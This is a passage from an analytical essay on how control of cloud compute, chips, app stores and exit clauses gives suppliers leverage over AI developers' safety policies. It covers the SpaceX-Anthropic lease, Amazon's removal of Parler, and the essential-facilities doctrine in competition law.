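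Frontier models are easier to replace than the hardware they run on. An application maker can usually switch to another developer's model, although the migration may be expensive, as the Brookings commentary found with GPT-3.5. The big cloud providers each offer a catalogue of several developers' models, which makes it easier to change models, but a customer that has built everything around one catalogue may find it harder to change clouds. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, remove one kind of control, because the developer cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's machine. They trail the best closed models by some months, so they are a poor replacement for a customer that needs the strongest model. Governments can also act very quickly at the model layer, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

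Android users can install apps from outside Google's store. On iPhones, Apple's store is the only ordinary way to install apps in most countries, but the European Union has required Apple to allow alternative stores. A chatbot also works in a browser, so a developer removed from the stores can still reach its users, though less conveniently. Apple therefore has less control over a chatbot than over an app that has to run on the phone itself.

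### Exclusivity by contract

Microsoft and OpenAI have largely dismantled the best-documented exclusive contract in AI. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and the companies reaffirmed this in 2023. Microsoft had rights over where OpenAI bought compute, which clouds could sell OpenAI's models, and who held a licence to its technology. The companies' statements show that these rights loosened at different times.

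Exclusive control of compute was the first to loosen. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it would replace its exclusivity over new capacity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft each new order first. Microsoft added that it had "approved OpenAI's ability to build additional capacity", mainly for research and training, so OpenAI had evidently needed its approval.

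A new agreement, which OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, ended the right of first refusal. OpenAI contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft would keep an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, and Azure would remain the only cloud that could host the API, until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. An independent panel would have to verify any claim that OpenAI had reached AGI.

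The October statement listed, among other changes, that OpenAI could now release open-weight models that meet certain capability criteria. This bears directly on safety, because whether to publish weights is one of the questions on which developers' safety judgments differ most. A contract with a cloud provider affected OpenAI's answer, although the statement did not present the criteria as a safety measure.

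On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. In a joint statement that day, OpenAI and Microsoft said that neither changed the terms between them (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's licence stayed exclusive, and Azure remained the exclusive host of OpenAI's stateless APIs, in which the server keeps no memory of earlier requests. Even stateless requests that came through the Amazon partnership would run on Azure. OpenAI could still buy compute elsewhere.

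Two months later, the companies gave up most of the terms they had just reaffirmed. Under the amended agreement OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft's licence runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may serve all its products on any cloud. Azure remains OpenAI's primary cloud, where new products normally appear first. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap.

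By the replacement test, the October 2025 agreement mattered more than the April one because it ended Microsoft's legal control over where OpenAI could get its compute, which determines whether OpenAI could leave. The exclusivity that survived until April mainly constrained others, such as Amazon's cloud customers who wanted OpenAI's models. Leaving would still be expensive because OpenAI owes Microsoft $250 billion of purchases. But Microsoft now depends on OpenAI too. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. Microsoft could still threaten to disconnect OpenAI, but carrying out the threat would be expensive.

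OpenAI still has exclusive arrangements. According to Foley, Amazon is the exclusive outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses that run AI agents. OpenAI has also obtained some exclusivity from Cerebras, which makes an alternative to Nvidia's processors. In the prospectus for its May 2026 public offering, Cerebras told investors that some customer agreements, including the one it signed with OpenAI in December 2025, restrict it from supporting or selling certain products and services to "certain named competitors" of those customers. The risk warning does not name the competitors, but Cerebras describes them as including leading participants in the AI industry.

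Here the buyer restricts the seller, and it is easy to see why Cerebras agreed. Its revenue in 2025 was $510 million, 86% of it from two related customers in the United Arab Emirates. It expects OpenAI to provide a large part of its revenue for years, and OpenAI has lent it $1 billion. The clause removes one possible supplier for any company it names, though Cerebras is far too small a part of the supply for this to give OpenAI exclusive control of accelerators. If several large developers signed similar clauses with several small chip companies, a developer trying to leave Nvidia might find many alternatives but few allowed to sell to it.

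The FTC staff found other kinds of restrictions. The partnerships generally required the developer to spend a large part of the cloud provider's investment on that provider's services. Anthropic's 2023 contract with Amazon, for example, reportedly required it to spend $4 billion over five years. Several partnerships also limited what the developer could share with other clouds. At least one effectively barred the developer from releasing a new model through its own API before launching it on its partner's cloud. Such a term is commercial, but it makes the release date depend on the partner's readiness, and a developer's safety policy often governs when to release.

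The staff thought that such terms, together with the technical difficulty of moving, could turn developers into long-term customers. They left open whether developers could have got the same money and machines without those terms. The study made no finding that anyone had broken the law, and two commissioners disagreed with part of it (Ferguson 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). The companies' evidence stops in September 2024, before Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their terms. The study explains well how a developer gets locked in, but it is weaker evidence that the biggest developers are locked in now.

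### Several clouds, one fabricator

The largest developers have worked hard to avoid depending on one supplier. Anthropic uses three kinds of chip, while OpenAI buys from Microsoft, Amazon and Google and has signed a $300 billion deal with Oracle. In the earlier formula, each new supplier lowers *s* for all the others. Software that runs on several kinds of chip raises *a*, because the developer can use whatever capacity becomes free.

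New suppliers help too. Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda are in the same business as CoreWeave, and Mistral has begun to look for capacity of its own. But some of this independence is more limited than it appears. Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave and has agreed to buy, until 2032, any capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell. A developer that leaves Microsoft for CoreWeave may therefore rely more on Nvidia.

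Using several cloud providers protects a developer from a demand that only one of them would make, but not from a demand imposed on all of them, such as an order from the American government. OpenAI uses Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, which are all American companies that such an order could reach.

Nvidia, Google and Amazon design different chips with different software, but TSMC makes nearly all of them. An earthquake or blockade that stopped TSMC would hit every cloud at once, much as a common cause makes every safety check fail together in the reliability model, and no contracts among the clouds would help.

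But stopping supply is different from imposing a safety term, which TSMC, like ASML, could aim at one developer only with the help of the companies in between. A cut-off would also take effect slowly. Chips already in data centres would continue to work, so the developer would mainly lose growth. Jackson and Hogg estimate that AI compute doubles about every six months. If that pace held, a developer stuck with its present chips would have a quarter of its rivals' compute after a year. That loss is severe enough to force a concession, but the developer would have months to negotiate or find another source, whereas a cloud provider could disconnect a customer in an afternoon.

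Using several clouds therefore gives a developer considerable protection against the cloud providers but very little against TSMC or a government. To protect itself against TSMC, a developer would need a second chip manufacturer, and some are looking for one. The Information reported in *Cerebras IPO Winners Include Foundation, Benchmark—and OpenAI* that Anthropic was in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip. Samsung, however, would still need ASML's machines to make the most advanced chips.

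## How control of a layer becomes power over safety terms

A cloud provider that can disconnect a developer in an afternoon can make a strong threat, but that alone doesn't give it a say over how the developer tests its models or what those models refuse to do. The provider gains that say only if it uses the threat to demand a change to something the developer would otherwise have decided for itself, and the developer finds refusing worse than complying. Otherwise, the developer depends on the provider for machines but still sets its own safety policy.

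### How controllers set terms

The most familiar route is a use policy, which lists what customers may not do with a service. Its effect depends on enforcement. According to *Anthropic, Amended*, in the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Total revenue was about $33 billion, so these customers supplied roughly $2 billion.

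A supplier can enforce its policy through termination rights. Some contracts let the supplier leave only if the customer breaks the rules, so somebody has to decide whether it did. Others let either side leave on notice for any reason, without explanation, so the supplier can enforce a safety term that the contract never mentions. The notice can be short. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) reports that in May 2026 xAI gave users less than two weeks' notice before shutting down eight of its models. One customer had just spent time and money moving to one of them. Nobody suggested that xAI had a safety reason, but a company that did could have moved just as fast.

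A controller can also build the rule into the technology. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Customers cannot break such a limit, so no one has to judge whether they did. But a researcher with a good reason for a request may get the same weaker answer as someone with a bad one.

Selection happens earlier, when the controller decides who gets access. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that he agreed to lease a data centre to Anthropic only after spending time with its senior staff to learn how they made Claude "good for humanity". A company that failed such an inspection would have no contract to sue on and might never learn why it failed.

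Finally, a controller can make its dependants pass terms on to their own customers. Amazon's cloud agreement covers the conduct of a customer's users as well as the customer's own, so Amazon can influence people it has no contract with. These terms accumulate, so an application maker may have to satisfy both its model developer's policy and the cloud provider's. A developer that wants to run one product on several clouds has to meet the strictest minimum that any of them sets. Adding suppliers therefore protects a developer against being cut off, but it can also add to the rules the developer must follow.

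### Floors and ceilings at work

In this invented example, six developers each decide how many of ten sensitive kinds of request their models should refuse. Without outside limits, they choose 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The table shows what happens when all six rent from a single controller that sets a minimum or maximum.

| Controller's term | Kinds of request each developer refuses | Developers overruled | Different policies left |
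|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Floor of 5 | 5, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Ceiling of 5 | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Floor of 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 5 | 1 |

A floor overrides only the developers below it, and a ceiling only those above it. A low floor may therefore reduce pluralism very little, while a high enough one eliminates it as completely as any ceiling could. Defending a safety term as "only a minimum" requires saying how high the minimum is and which developers were below it.

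The reason a developer was below the floor also matters. If it refused few requests out of carelessness, the floor overrides no considered judgment. But if it had concluded that refusals do harm, for example when a model will not tell a drug user's family how much of a drug is dangerous, the floor overrides a safety judgment, just as a ban on publishing weights can.

In the table, everyone knows the number, but many real terms are vague, and developers learn how strict they are only when the controller applies them. A sensible developer that depends on the controller will avoid anything it thinks the controller might dislike, including things the controller would have allowed. A vague term can therefore change a developer's policy even if the controller never enforces it.

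### The SpaceX lease

The best-known vague term in AI concerns Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026, built it in 2024 to train its chatbot, Grok, but Grok did not have enough users to fill it. An analyst quoted by Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, put Grok's revenue at under $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on course for more than $40 billion. Anthropic was badly short of compute. Dario Amodei said that its revenue and usage had grown at a rate of 80-fold a year in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

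Anthropic announced on 6 May that it would take all the capacity of Colossus 1, more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Musk wrote on X that SpaceX launches satellites for competitors on "fair terms and pricing" and would likewise provide compute to AI companies that were "taking the right steps to ensure it is good for humanity". SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if a customer's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

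This is a safety term, but its legal standing is unknown. Roytburg notes that the condition did not appear in the press release and may or may not be in the contract. SpaceX has kept the agreements out of its public filings. When staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked about this in May, SpaceX replied that it had signed the agreements in the ordinary course of business and did not have to file them.

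Musk wrote the term, and Willison presumes that Musk would also decide what counts as harming humanity. Willison calls this a new kind of supply-chain risk for Anthropic. Musk did not mention any appeal. A court could at least ask whether SpaceX had applied the condition honestly if it is in the contract, but would have nothing to interpret if it exists only on X.

The condition, as Musk worded it, could let him object to Claude for being too cautious as well as too reckless, although it sounds like a minimum safety standard. In February he had called Anthropic "evil" and "misanthropic" and accused it of hating Western civilisation. Those complaints were about the company's values, and someone who held them might think that a model does harm by refusing too much or lecturing its users.

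The notice clause probably matters more than the post. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that, according to SpaceX's share sale prospectus, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and either side could leave on 90 days' notice. Musk then described the deal as a 180-day lease that either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* quotes him: "The short term was our request, not Anthropic’s." He promised "a reasonable off-ramp" but warned that SpaceX might need the machines back if compute became very scarce.

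The companies enlarged the deal over the summer. In its October prospectus, Anthropic reported that it had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI subsidiary, over terms running into 2029. The rate would be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Either side may cancel each of the two agreements on 90 days' written notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Compared with the terms SpaceX published in June, the monthly rate is almost two and a half times as high, and the earliest date for giving notice has moved from August 2026 to January 2027 (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*).

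SpaceX cannot end the agreements by giving notice until January, so a right to reclaim the compute for harm to humanity would be valuable to it before then, if the contract contains one. After that, the right would add little except speed, because SpaceX could give notice without showing that Claude had harmed anyone. If it gave notice as soon as the agreements allow, Anthropic would lose the machines under the first agreement by early April and those under the second by the end of May.

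When somebody on X told Musk in July that he could kill Anthropic by cutting off its compute, he replied that he "would never cut them off in a way that hurt them badly", Star-Telegram reports. He also admitted that he had been "clearly wrong" about the company and called it the leader in AI. No demand from SpaceX to change Claude has become public, though Musk has continued to criticise the model. His assurance is only a statement of intent. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80% chance of lasting two years and attributed the rest of the risk to Musk, who he said "can change his mind".

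### The exit clause as a lever

In November, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya suggested on the *All-In* podcast that SpaceX could cancel the agreements if computing power became scarce, then offer Anthropic the same machines at two or three times the price. Anthropic would have little choice but to pay. Musk replied on X that the clause works in both directions, because SpaceX's revenue would fall if computing power became plentiful and cheap. He added that neither side should complain about how the bet turned out. *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, includes both remarks.

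Palihapitiya was describing a hold-up, in which one party waits until its partner has committed itself and can no longer easily leave, then demands better terms. Patent holders can do this to manufacturers who have already built the patented technology into their products. A supplier could ask for a change in safety policy instead of a higher price.

The following example is illustrative, and its figures do not describe any real contract. A developer rents machines that earn it $1 billion a month after costs. Its supplier can end the lease on 3 months' notice, and the developer needs 9 months to replace the machines. If the supplier gives notice, the developer goes without them for 9 − 3 = 6 months and loses $6 billion. It will therefore accept any safety term that costs it less than $6 billion, counting both lost business and whatever value it places on keeping its own policy. In general,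 if *R* is the replacement time, *N* the notice period and *v* the monthly value of the capacity, the most a developer will give up is

(*R* − *N*) × *v*

The notice period matters as much as the replacement time. If replacement took nine months and the contract gave nine months' notice, the threat would be worth nothing. Replacement can take far longer, though. Musk says that SpaceX can bring a data centre into operation in eight or nine months but that its competitors usually need two and a half years. In the example, a developer that had to wait 30 months would lose $27 billion. Palihapitiya's scenario assumed that replacement would slow down as newly elected Democratic governors withdrew tax breaks and held up construction. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had campaigned for a pause on approving new data centres.

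A second supplier reduces the loss. If it can take over 60% of the work at once, the developer loses 40% of $1 billion a month for six months, or $2.4 billion, and can refuse any term that costs more than that.

The other limit is the rent the supplier would lose by carrying out its threat. Suppose the rent is $400 million a month and the supplier needs eight months from the day it gives notice to find another tenant. The developer keeps paying during the three-month notice period, so the supplier loses five months' rent, or $2 billion. It will carry out the threat only if the safety term is worth more than that to it. A developer that knows this can refuse minor demands with some confidence. In a severe shortage, though, the supplier may have a new tenant waiting and would lose no rent by carrying out the threat.

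This protection is weakest where the safety dispute is most serious. A landlord won't give up $2 billion because he prefers a different policy on political jokes, but he will if he sincerely believes that a model could kill millions of people, and he might if he has talked himself into believing it.

Leverage also declines over time. The developer can give in to a demand and start looking for other machines the same day. Six months later, those machines are only three months away. Since the notice period is also three months, the developer can then withdraw its agreement without losing service. A hold-up therefore secures compliance only for a limited time, unless replacements stay unavailable.

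Finally, the more leverage a supplier uses to raise its charges, the less it has left to demand safety terms. In the example, if the supplier raises its charges by $5 billion, the developer will give up only another $1 billion to avoid a cut-off. Companies mostly want money, which may be why the public argument about the SpaceX clause was over price. That preference is also a reason to expect suppliers to make fewer safety demands than their leverage would allow.

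### How much leverage SpaceX has

The real figures show strong leverage on both sides. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, including $5.0 billion on short-term capacity. Cape Fear Advisors notes that SpaceX received about $5.0 billion that quarter from a single unnamed customer, which Bloomberg reported to be Anthropic. Neither company's filings link the two sums, but they are about equal. If they are the same money, SpaceX supplied about half of Anthropic's compute by cost. Its share by number of machines would be smaller, because Anthropic says it pays much more for short-term capacity than under its long-term contracts.

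Losing half its compute probably wouldn't shut Anthropic down. Kahn reports that in the first half of the year the company spent $2.4 billion on running Claude for customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models, so customers accounted for about a fifth of the total. By the formula for a developer with several suppliers, Anthropic could lose half its compute and still serve all its customers if its other machines could take on the work, but it would have to cut research computing by nearly two thirds. This estimate is crude because the figures come from different quarters and usage has been growing quickly, but it suggests that SpaceX could threaten Anthropic's next model more easily than its present service. A safety-minded developer might accept slower progress on its next model to keep its policy, although its competitors would gain on it.

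The timing favours SpaceX. According to Anthropic's amended prospectus, about $213.8 billion of its commitments can still be terminated or depend on conditions, such as a supplier's ability to raise money. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. Either side can end the SpaceX agreements well before then, and if SpaceX cancelled, much of the capacity meant for later years would arrive too late to help. Firmer contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others cover some of the gap, and if their machines came early, Anthropic could be the one to cancel. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop the SpaceX lease first because it costs more.

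SpaceX would find Anthropic hard to replace. The same unnamed customer provided 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, more than the US government did (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*). Google pays SpaceX about $920 million a month, so SpaceX would need more than three further tenants of Google's size to make up for Anthropic's $3.1 billion. In June SpaceX told the SEC that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", but it was then trying to show that it did not depend on Anthropic, and the lease was less than half as large as it is now.

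SpaceX and Anthropic appear to be growing more dependent on each other. Musk said in November that Anthropic wanted another 10 gigawatts, according to Seyfferth (2026), in *Musk*. That is more than thirty times the 300 megawatts Anthropic announced in May. If SpaceX supplied it on the same terms, each company could do the other much more damage by leaving, but only SpaceX has claimed a right to judge Anthropic's AI.

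### Amazon and Parler

Amazon's removal of the social network Parler in 2021 shows what happens when a supplier carries out the threat. Parler ran on Amazon's cloud, moderated lightly and had a largely right-wing American audience. Over several weeks Amazon sent it about a hundred examples of posts that encouraged violence. On 6 January supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol. Three days later Amazon told Parler that it would suspend the account, and the site went offline late on 10 January.

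Parler asked a federal court in Seattle to make Amazon restore the service while it sued. It argued that the contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach, and it accused Amazon of conspiring with Twitter, a rival network that was also an Amazon customer. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused on 21 January. In *Parler v. Amazon Web Services*, she relied on a separate clause that let Amazon suspend a customer immediately if it determined that the customer or its users had broken the agreement. Parler had not denied the breach. She found the evidence of a conspiracy very slight, and she rejected the idea that the public interest favoured making Amazon host violent content.

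Amazon had written the safety term in a standard agreement, and Amazon judged the breach. Parler did have an appeal, but a narrow one. The court considered whether Amazon had followed its own contract and whether it had broken competition law. It did not have to decide whether Parler's approach to moderation was reasonable, or whether a fairer supplier would have given it another week. (The ruling was also preliminary. Parler later dropped the federal case and sued in a state court.)

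Amazon's term set a minimum level of moderation, and Parler moderated less than that on principle. Light moderation was the point of the service, so Amazon's demand for more overrode the judgment Parler most wanted to keep. Amazon had far more leverage, since Parler was too small a customer for its loss to matter. Amazon gave about a day's notice, and Parler, which several other hosts turned away, took about five weeks to get back online with a small provider.

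Still, Parler came back without giving up its policy on the open web, though it did give way at the app-store layer. Apple and Google had removed its app from their stores in the same few days, and Apple let it back in the spring, after Parler agreed to stricter moderation in the iPhone version. Some posts hidden in that version remained visible elsewhere. Apple's judgment replaced Parler's only where Apple had control, as the replacement test would predict, because Parler could find another host but not another way onto most iPhones.

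AI developers are much bigger customers than Parler was, so a supplier loses more by removing them. But a developer that needs hundreds of thousands of accelerators has very few other suppliers to choose from, while many companies rent out the ordinary servers that Parler needed.

### Project Glasswing

Developers also control who can use their models. In April 2026 Anthropic finished a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too good at hacking for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. No one else could use the model for that purpose.

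How much they lost depends on how far ahead the model was. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. A security team left out of the programme might have had to wait some months for an equally capable model. But the older models may have been nearly as useful for the task it cared about most, finding flaws before attackers did.

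Anthropic decided what the danger was, what reasons justified access and which organisations qualified. An organisation it turned down could ask again or wait. Breaches seldom needed judging, because the main safety term was the selection itself. The wait was shorter than the seven-month estimate implied. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with its safeguards switched on, replacing selection with a technical limit that applied to everyone.

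Project Glasswing was compatible with pluralism among developers, although it looks at first like the clearest case of exclusive control over safety. Anthropic alone decided who could use the strongest hacking model, and a maintainer of neglected free software might reasonably have thought that wider access would be safer. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and OpenAI and Google remained free to judge theirs differently. Pluralism requires that each developer can refuse customers, because Anthropic could not have acted on its own view if it had been obliged to serve everybody.

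Musk's condition on the Memphis lease differs from a refusal to sell a dangerous product because it concerns the behaviour of a model that another company built. A supplier that refuses to sell exercises its own judgment, and a customer who disagrees loses a tool. But if a supplier makes continued service depend on how a developer's model behaves, it can change the developer's judgment everywhere that model runs, including on other suppliers' machines.

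The distinction protects pluralism only while the developer can make its own decision. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, apparently because officials feared the wrong people would get hold of its hacking capabilities. Anthropic could presumably have declined that request, but not the export-control order that followed in June.

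## Essential facilities: when the owner of a bottleneck must give access

Companies may normally choose their customers. Amazon dropped Parler and Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview, and neither had to show that its choice was fair to those it excluded. Under a narrow exception in competition law, a court may order the owner of an essential facility to give rivals access. Such an order could remove much of a controller's leverage over a developer that it threatens to disconnect. But the developer would first have to show that its complaint fits a body of law developed in cases about railways, telephone lines and newspaper deliveries.

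### From Terminal Railroad to Trinko

In the early twentieth century, a group of railway companies owned every crossing of the Mississippi at St. Louis, which consisted of two bridges and a ferry company. The American government sued to break up the group under the Sherman Act, the country's main competition statute. In Terminal Railroad (1912), the Supreme Court instead ordered the group to admit competing railways on fair terms. Guggenberger (2021), in *The Essential Facilities Doctrine in the Digital Economy*, notes that the Court left the companies to negotiate those terms themselves, with the threat of a break-up to encourage agreement.

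Otter Tail Power sold electricity to towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some of the towns decided to run their own local supply, the company refused to sell them power wholesale or to carry other producers' power over its lines. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that Otter Tail had unlawfully used its control of the lines to protect its retail business.

Neither judgment used the phrase "essential facility". According to Guggenberger, the first American court to rely on the doctrine by name was a federal appeals court in Washington, in a 1977 dispute over whether a new football team could use the city's stadium. Six years later, in MCI v. AT&T, another appeals court wrote the test that lawyers still cite. MCI sold long-distance calls but could not reach its customers without AT&T's local network, and AT&T refused to connect it. Under the test, a plaintiff must show four things:

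1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

The same court later read the feasibility requirement as covering every legitimate business reason for a refusal. An owner would presumably raise a safety reason under that requirement.

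Aspen Skiing (1985) concerned two competing ski resorts in Colorado that had sold a joint six-day pass for years. After a quarrel over how to divide the revenue, the larger resort withdrew and refused to sell the smaller one lift passes even at full retail price. Few skiers wanted to spend a week at the smaller resort alone, and the Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict against the larger one. A company that turns down full-price sales is probably giving up money now to weaken a competitor, and later courts have looked for that kind of sacrifice. The justices said in a footnote that they did not need to consider the essential facilities doctrine.

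The Court retreated in Trinko (2004). A 1996 statute required Verizon to share its local telephone network with rivals, and a law firm that was a customer of one rival sued, claiming that Verizon had served the rivals badly. The Court found no antitrust violation. Verizon had never shared its network voluntarily, so it had not abandoned a profitable arrangement as the Aspen resort had, and regulators already supervised access. The Court added that it had never recognised an essential facilities doctrine and did not need to decide whether one existed. Hovenkamp (2022), in *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech*, reports that most federal appeals courts responded with proof requirements so strict that plaintiffs can hardly ever win.

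Courts rarely require a company to deal with its rivals, but they still can. *Antitrust for the AI Era* (Kanter, 2026), a presentation by a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, quotes a 2020 appeals court ruling that rejected Comcast's claim that Trinko had ended the duty to deal with rivals. But newer cases show how much depends on whether a court classifies the conduct as a refusal to deal. Network Law Review reports that in January 2026 another appeals court classified Apple's decision to stop sharing certain data with outside app developers as a refusal to deal, so the strict rules for such cases applied even though Apple had shared the data before.

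### Bronner and the cases outside it

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position. Oscar Bronner, publisher of the small Austrian daily Der Standard, brought the leading case on refusals to give access after Mediaprint, a much larger publisher, would not include the paper in its nationwide home-delivery service. In 1998 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that such a refusal is abusive only if access is indispensable to the applicant's business, the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the applicant, and the owner has no objective justification.

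Bronner failed to show that Mediaprint's home-delivery service was indispensable. He could sell his paper by post or in shops, and these alternatives counted even if they were less good than home delivery. It also didn't matter that Der Standard was too small to pay for its own delivery service, because he had to show that a second service would be uneconomic even for newspapers with a circulation like Mediaprint's. By the same reasoning, a start-up could not demand access to a cloud provider's machines merely because it cannot afford a data centre, if a company of the provider's size could build one.

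Later rulings confined the Bronner conditions mainly to outright refusals. *A Landmark Judgment in the Refusal to Deal Doctrine* (Fahraeus and Preti, 2026) traces this change through TeliaSonera (2011), Slovak Telekom (2021) and Google Shopping (2024). Each concerned a company that gave rivals access but on unfair terms, and the Court did not require proof that access was indispensable. It reasoned that ordering a company to treat an existing customer better interferes less with freedom of contract than ordering it to take on a new one.

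Houthoff's *Court of Justice clarifies applicability of essential facilities doctrine* (2026), a law firm's note, lists two more situations in which Bronner does not apply, where regulation already requires access and where public funds, not the dominant company, paid for the infrastructure. In Lukoil, decided in December 2025, the Court nevertheless applied Bronner to oil storage and transport facilities that the Bulgarian state had built, provided that Lukoil owned them and had acquired them under competitive conditions. A company counts as the owner if it can decide who gets access, but not if a law or contract forbids it to refuse. A government that subsidises data centres could therefore require the operator by contract to give other developers access, and the operator would then lose the protection of Bronner.

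### Android Auto

Android Auto is Google's system for showing smartphone apps on a car's dashboard screen. Google supplies templates that outside developers use to adapt their apps to it. In 2018 the Italian energy company Enel, which managed more than 60% of Italy's charging stations for electric cars, launched JuicePass, an app that let drivers find and reserve stations. That September, Enel asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto.

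Google refused, at first because it had templates only for multimedia and messaging apps. When Enel insisted, Google cited security and the cost of developing a new template, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025). Fahraeus and Preti add that Google offered to show Enel's charging information in Google Maps instead, or to let Enel build separate apps for individual car makers. Enel pointed out that Google's own navigation apps, Google Maps and Waze, ran on Android Auto even though they were not multimedia or messaging apps. It also said drivers would operate JuicePass in the car by voice alone.

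Enel complained to the Italian competition authority in February 2019. Google published a template for experimental charging apps in October 2020, but the authority fined it more than €102 million the next year. The authority considered that JuicePass competed with Google Maps for users and their data, and that any safety risk was manageable. Google appealed, and Italy's highest administrative court put five questions to the Court of Justice.

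On 25 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a dominant company that developed a platform for others to use, and not solely for its own business, can abuse its position by refusing to make an app work with it, even if the app could do without the platform, according to the press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025). It is enough that the platform makes the app more attractive to consumers and that the refusal could hinder competition. An app maker that has kept growing can still win, because it might have grown faster with access. Admitting one more app does not fundamentally alter the economic model of a company that built its platform for outsiders, so the reasons for protecting the owner in Bronner have less force.

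The Court accepted that Google could refuse to develop a template for a kind of app that lacked one if doing so would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or if interoperability was technically impossible. The lack of a template did not by itself justify refusal. Unless its refusal is justified, a dominant company must develop the template within a reasonable period. It may ask for appropriate payment, which should reflect the applicant's needs, the actual cost of the work and the owner's right to benefit from it. The owner must first put forward its justification, and the authority must then show why it fails.

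In October 2025 the Italian court upheld the authority's decision but told the authority to recalculate the fine. The law allows a security defence, but the court rejected Google's on the evidence. An internal document suggested that Google had kept JuicePass out as a policy choice, not for security, and Google had meanwhile admitted another company's app, Kakao.

Lawyers still disagree about how much the ruling changed. In Chillin'Competition's *What Lukoil means for the refusal to deal doctrines* (2026), Pablo Ibáñez Colomo argues that Bronner himself might have won under it, because Mediaprint already delivered a rival paper. Luc Peeperkorn replied that Mediaprint also printed that paper, whereas Bronner wanted only delivery. A Google lawyer who worked on the case objected that Enel had asked for something that did not yet exist and took ten months to develop. Fahraeus and Preti worry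 that the Bronner test would no longer protect digital platforms, because almost all of them depend on outsiders. They also find it hard to classify products that opened up later, as the iPhone did after launching without third-party apps.

### The dispute over the doctrine

Guggenberger wants American courts to revive the doctrine for digital platforms. He thinks they have spent decades rewarding innovation by monopolists and paid too little attention to competitors in neighbouring markets, or in markets that do not exist yet. He also criticises the economic theorem that a monopolist can take its whole profit at the bottleneck and has nothing to gain from shutting out rivals elsewhere. He thinks this is true only in exceptional situations, which courts have treated as the rule.

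The usual reply is that forced sharing discourages building. Suppose a company can spend $10 billion developing a new facility, with an even chance of success. If it succeeds and doesn't have to share the facility, it will earn $24 billion. Its expected earnings are $12 billion, so it goes ahead. Now suppose the law requires it to admit direct competitors, which cuts its earnings from a successful facility to $16 billion. Its expected earnings fall to $8 billion, so it does not build, and there is no facility to share. An access fee could restore the incentive, but only if it brought in more than $4 billion. A judge who looked only at the successful facility might overlook the risk of failure and think that fee excessive.

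Hovenkamp separates two kinds of refusal. He imagines a company with the only satellites that can bring fast internet to rural areas. If it refuses to let other internet providers use them, it protects the monopoly it built, much as a patent holder does by refusing licences. He calls this a primary refusal and would allow it unless another law, such as patent or regulatory law, requires otherwise. If the company blocks rival internet telephone services from running over the satellites, it extends its monopoly into a second market where others were already competing. He would judge such secondary refusals by the rules for tying, in which a seller uses one product to force a second on its customers. In the example above, losing the monopoly on a side business might cut the company's earnings from $24 billion to $22 billion, but it would still build.

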